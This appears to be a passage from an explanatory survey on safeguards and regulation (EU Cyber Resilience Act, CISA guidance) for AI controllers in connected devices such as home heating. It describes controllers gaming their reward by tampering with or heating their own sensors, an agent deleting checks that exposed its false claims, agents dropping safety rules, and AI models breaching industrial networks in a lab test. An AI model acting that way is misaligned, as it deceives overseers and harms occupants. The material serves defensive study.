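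The survey notes that these were two experiments, not a long rollout. It also doesn't treat Google's better-known work on cooling data centres as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning, because that would require a public first-hand source showing that the controller learned in this way.

The comfort limits are also an imperfect check, because a controller could stay within them at every sensor and still leave somebody cold between sensors, as the original heating controller did. A field test for self-exploitation would need thermometers that the controller does not use, or at least a count of complaints from the people in the building. It would also have to run long enough to include some unusual weather.

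## Safeguards and rules for networks of connected devices

Connected devices can defeat their own purpose by gaming a measurement, working against one another, encountering behaviour their training didn't cover, or failing at the same time as their copies. No single safeguard prevents all four problems. Researchers have tested a few safeguards on learned systems, but others are ordinary engineering practices that have rarely been tested against a system searching for ways to raise its score.

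### A second thermometer

The most direct protection against gaming is to judge a controller by a sensor it cannot influence. Suppose a heating controller's reward depends on a thermostat in the hall, and the owner puts a second thermometer in the bedroom that reports only to the owner's phone. The table uses invented daily averages, in °C.

| What the controller does | Hall reading | Bedroom reading | Gap | True bedroom temperature |
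|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heats both rooms | 21 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Heats only the hall | 21 | 16 | 5 | 16 |
| Heats only the hall and recalibrates the bedroom thermometer | 21 | 20 | 1 | 16 |

The hall reading never changes, so the controller gets the same temperature reward in every row. When it heats only the hall, the problem shows in the gap between the readings. An open bedroom window could produce the same gap, so the owner should switch back to the old thermostat for a few days. If the gap shrinks to 1°C and widens again when the learned controller returns, the controller is the likely cause.

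The check fails in the last row because the controller can influence both sensors. It might do so without a calibration command, for example by running a fan heater beside the bedroom thermometer. Training can also teach it to manipulate the second sensor if engineers deduct points from its reward whenever the gap exceeds 2°C. Training will then favor the easiest way to close the gap, which may be to warm one corner of the bedroom. Even without a deduction, engineers select for policies that avoid the alarm if they discard every policy that sets it off and retrain until one doesn't.

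The thermometer is cheap, but investigating its alarms may be expensive. Suppose the daily gap under the old thermostat follows a bell curve with an average of 1°C and a standard deviation of 0.3°C. An alarm set at 2°C would go off by mistake about once every six years in one flat, but about four times a day for a company monitoring 10,000 flats.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance on using AI with the computers that control physical equipment. It warns that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. It suggests training staff to check an AI system's output against other sensors, such as vibration gauges, or against their own senses.

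This is advice rather than a test result. The best experimental support comes from the robot arm that opened the wrong drawer. Its learned score rewarded the mistake, but an independent record of the drawers revealed it. Engineers should compare the two readings, because blending them into one estimate would hide the difference between them. Li and colleagues also list the fragility of systems that combine several sensors as an overlooked problem in robot safety.

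### Checks the system cannot rewrite

A self-modifying system can raise its score by removing a check, as one agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine did when it deleted the markers that exposed its false claims. The remedy is to keep the check where the system cannot edit it. In the AIDE² experiment, reward hacking fell after selection on private data, though the researchers measured this in only one run.

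If a language model runs the home, a rule in its instructions is not out of reach in this sense. Wibowo and Polyzos (2026) explain in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* that a model can consider only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation grows too long, the software drops some of it, and may drop the safety rules at the beginning first. If an owner tells the agent in October never to heat the nursery above 22°C, the agent may no longer have that rule in January.

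Wibowo and Polyzos recommend "pinning" such rules so that the software never drops them, and adding guardrails outside the model. Pinning keeps the model from forgetting a rule, but the model can still misapply it. A limit in the radiator valve's own software works whether or not the model remembers it. The two also warn that an agent which revises its plans in response to criticism may drop its safety constraints if somebody complains that a plan is too cautious. The source of the criticism therefore needs protection too.

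Moving a check to another computer on the same network may not protect it from a capable agent. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports a laboratory test by the consultancy Booz Allen. Starting from a breach at the edge of a network, AI models reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes, and they met every objective in eight scenarios. The test measured how well the models could attack, not whether they would do so unprompted. A small heating policy that can only move valves has no such abilities.

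A check that nobody can easily change is also hard to correct. If an installer sets a mechanical cut-out too low, the flat will be cold on the coldest nights until somebody comes to adjust it. It is unclear how well software checks work in networks. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* examined 22 experimental studies of attacks on agents and found that most used single agents and few tested defences against an attacker who adapts to them.

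### Limits and permissions

Fixed limits on commands reduce the damage from any kind of failure, including behaviour the designers never anticipated. A software limit should apply to the result as well as to each command. For example, a rule that lets water temperature rise by at most 0.5°C every five minutes still allows a rise of 6°C an hour. Likewise, penalising unusual doses from the simulated insulin pump did not help until the penalty also covered unusual patient states.

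Limits do little to prevent gaming. A controller can leave a bedroom at 16°C without breaking any limit on the boiler, and enforcing a minimum bedroom temperature requires a bedroom sensor, whose readings the controller might also manipulate. Limits can also block the right action in rare conditions. During a severe frost, for example, the boiler may need to run unusually hot.

Limiting permissions prevents some exploits altogether, such as recalibrating a sensor or warming it with a fan heater. The main support for this is a theoretical result that removing policies never adds a value inversion. Limiting permissions also leaves fewer interactions between devices to check.

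CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) recommends minimum permissions as a defence against attackers who use AI agents. For AI in industrial control, CISA and its partners encourage operators to send data out of the control network to the AI system, so that the system needs no lasting access to the network. Such a system could still recommend valve settings, but a person or a simpler program would have to apply them, and some of the energy saving might be lost. Limiting permissions can't stop a controller from heating only the hall, because it needs control of the radiator valves to do its job.

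### Several suppliers and a manual fallback

Buying from several suppliers is meant to stop copies from failing together. In the earlier example of 1,000 controllers with a correlation of 0.1 between their failures, the standard deviation was about 32 failures a day. If failures are uncorrelated between suppliers, splitting the controllers equally between two suppliers reduces it to about 22, and splitting them among ten reduces it to about 10. But if two suppliers' products have a failure correlation of 0.05, for example because they started from the same model, using both reduces it only to about 27.

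The evidence that different suppliers' products would fail independently is weak. The simulated robot learned to open the wrong drawer with two different reward models. Mixing suppliers can also create conflicts, like the one between the heater and the air conditioner. CISA links poor compatibility between systems to higher maintenance costs and harder recovery. Using several suppliers makes more sense for a city or a power company than for a household, which usually has only one heating system.

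A manual fallback can end any of these failures once somebody notices. The agencies advise operators to ensure that every process involving AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control, and to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person involved. A heating controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so in practice a person could review only the unusual ones.

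The fallback in a flat may be just the old thermostat, but a factory needs staff who still know how to run the equipment, and the agencies warn that reliance on AI erodes those skills. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, cites a survey in which only 15 per cent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. A fallback also doesn't help when a problem, such as a cold bedroom, goes unreported.

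### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets binding security rules for most hardware and software sold in the EU that people can be expected to connect to a device or network. It also covers any cloud service that the manufacturer provides and the product needs in order to work. The Act therefore covers both a smart thermostat and the manufacturer's service for controlling it from a phone. Medical devices and cars have their own laws, so the Act does not apply to an insulin pump or a self-driving car.

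The Act may also not cover the AI agent that controls the devices. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of official guidance, an app installed on a phone counts as a product, but software that users only access remotely does not. If an owner connects another company's online AI agent to the heating, the Act could cover every device in the flat but not the agent.

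Manufacturers must assess security risks, including their effects on users' health and safety. They may not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must control access to it, protect its commands and settings from unauthorised changes, and record relevant activity. They must also deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter.

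These duties take effect in stages. The Act entered into force in December 2024. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms that since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The main obligations apply from 11 December 2027. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announced non-binding guidance in July 2026 and gave the same date.

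The reporting duty covers products already on the market by that date, but the main obligations apply to them only if somebody substantially modifies them afterwards. A thermostat sold in the summer of 2027 could therefore run for 15 years without having to meet the main obligations. Manufacturers may also have little time to use some of the technical standards, because the timeline in the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* schedules one set for 30 October 2027, six weeks before the main obligations begin.

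Most of the Act concerns outside attackers. It defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that "an adversary" could use in practice, and an actively exploited vulnerability as one that a malicious actor has already used. No attacker is involved when a controller heats only the hall, so these provisions would not stop a manufacturer from selling it.

Reward tampering is closer to what the European Union set out to prevent. The duty to protect commands, programs and settings covers any change that the user has not authorised, whoever or whatever makes it. A controller that recalibrates its own thermostat would arguably show a breach of this duty. Manufacturers must state in their early warning about a severe incident whether they suspect a malicious act, which implies that an incident without one can also be reportable. Products must also limit their harm to services that other devices provide,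 which might apply to a controller that uses up a shared hub's capacity. These readings are uncertain. Product Compliance Institute's *Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Act also has little on products that keep learning after they are sold. A change counts as a substantial modification if it affects compliance with the security requirements or alters the product's intended purpose. According to Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the Commission's draft guidance called for a case-by-case assessment that also considers how the risks have changed. If a controller retrains itself until it heats only the hall, its stated purpose and security stay the same, so the change would probably not count as a substantial modification.

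The EU's AI Act may be more relevant because it requires accuracy and robustness as well as security. But those requirements apply only to AI systems that the law classes as high-risk, which probably excludes an ordinary home heating controller. A high-risk product can meet the AI Act's security requirement by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, but it must still meet the requirements for accuracy and robustness.

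### Guidance for industry and for AI agents

The nine agencies' guidance on industrial control covers failures that involve no attacker more fully than the Cyber Resilience Act does. CISA and its partners warn about model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as conditions change, and about AI that bypasses safety processes. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial settings. They also want suppliers to tell customers about any sign that an AI product can take inappropriate action, which could include gaming its objective. The guidance is voluntary and is meant for operators of critical infrastructure, not households.

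Its table of known risks has no entry for a system that games its own score, an omission that matters in one of its own examples. A fictional company wants AI to predict generator failures, and will judge the project partly by whether downtime falls by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent. A system that led the company to postpone maintenance could improve both figures until generators began to break down. The company also requires reliable predictions, which should eventually expose the problem, but perhaps only after the company had declared the project a success.

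Guidance for AI agents deals more directly with a system's own conduct. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes ten voluntary practices that CISA, the National Security Agency and the standards body NIST published in October for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents in which an agent goes rogue. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, in the same month, US agencies urged developers of the most advanced models to strengthen the closed environments in which they test them. This guidance is well suited to an agent that breaks into another system, but not to a thermostat whose learned policy leaves one room cold.

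### Whether existing law is enough

The best argument for relying on existing law is that safety law already covers harm from any cause, so it applies to a heater that starts a fire whether a hacker or the heater's own training caused the fault. Much of the EU's general product safety regulation applies to risks that the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover, unless a more specific safety law applies. The Act's preamble also calls on authorities to act against a product that complies with the Act but still endangers health or safety, if necessary by recalling it. Liability law, which the EU revised for defective products in 2024, gives manufacturers a financial reason to prevent such harm.

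Manufacturers could also train their controllers just to pass a new performance test. If the law required every controller to keep a thermometer in the middle of each room above 18°C, manufacturers would train for that reading, even if the rest of the room stayed cold. The field trials in commercial cooling went well, and the Act's main obligations have not yet taken effect, so there is a reasonable case for waiting.

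But safety and liability law work best when the harm is serious and somebody can trace its cause. Suppose that gaming costs each of 10,000 households €30 a year in wasted energy. The total is €300,000 a year, but no household would go to court over its share, and most would never notice. The Cyber Resilience Act lets consumer groups sue on behalf of many people, but only over breaches of the Act, and gaming alone may not be a breach. Responsibility is also unclear when two products conflict. The heater and the air conditioner that cancel each other out may both be safe and work as advertised, and their manufacturers may never have tested them together.

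Current campaigns for stricter rules are mostly about preventing attacks. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that an industry coalition wants binding standards for control systems owned by US federal agencies. These agencies use more than 8,000 buildings with heating, power and other automated systems. The coalition pointed to attacks on hundreds of water systems, where many of the affected devices had default passwords or none. Better passwords would help prevent such attacks, but they would not stop an AI controller from exploiting flaws in how its performance is scored.

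Requiring manufacturers to measure and report self-exploitation is easier to justify than setting a new performance standard, because nobody knows how common the problem is in homes and offices. A manufacturer could place independent thermometers in a random sample of buildings and publish their readings alongside its controllers' scores. It would have to change the sample every year and keep the readings out of training, or the controllers would eventually learn to exploit those thermometers too.
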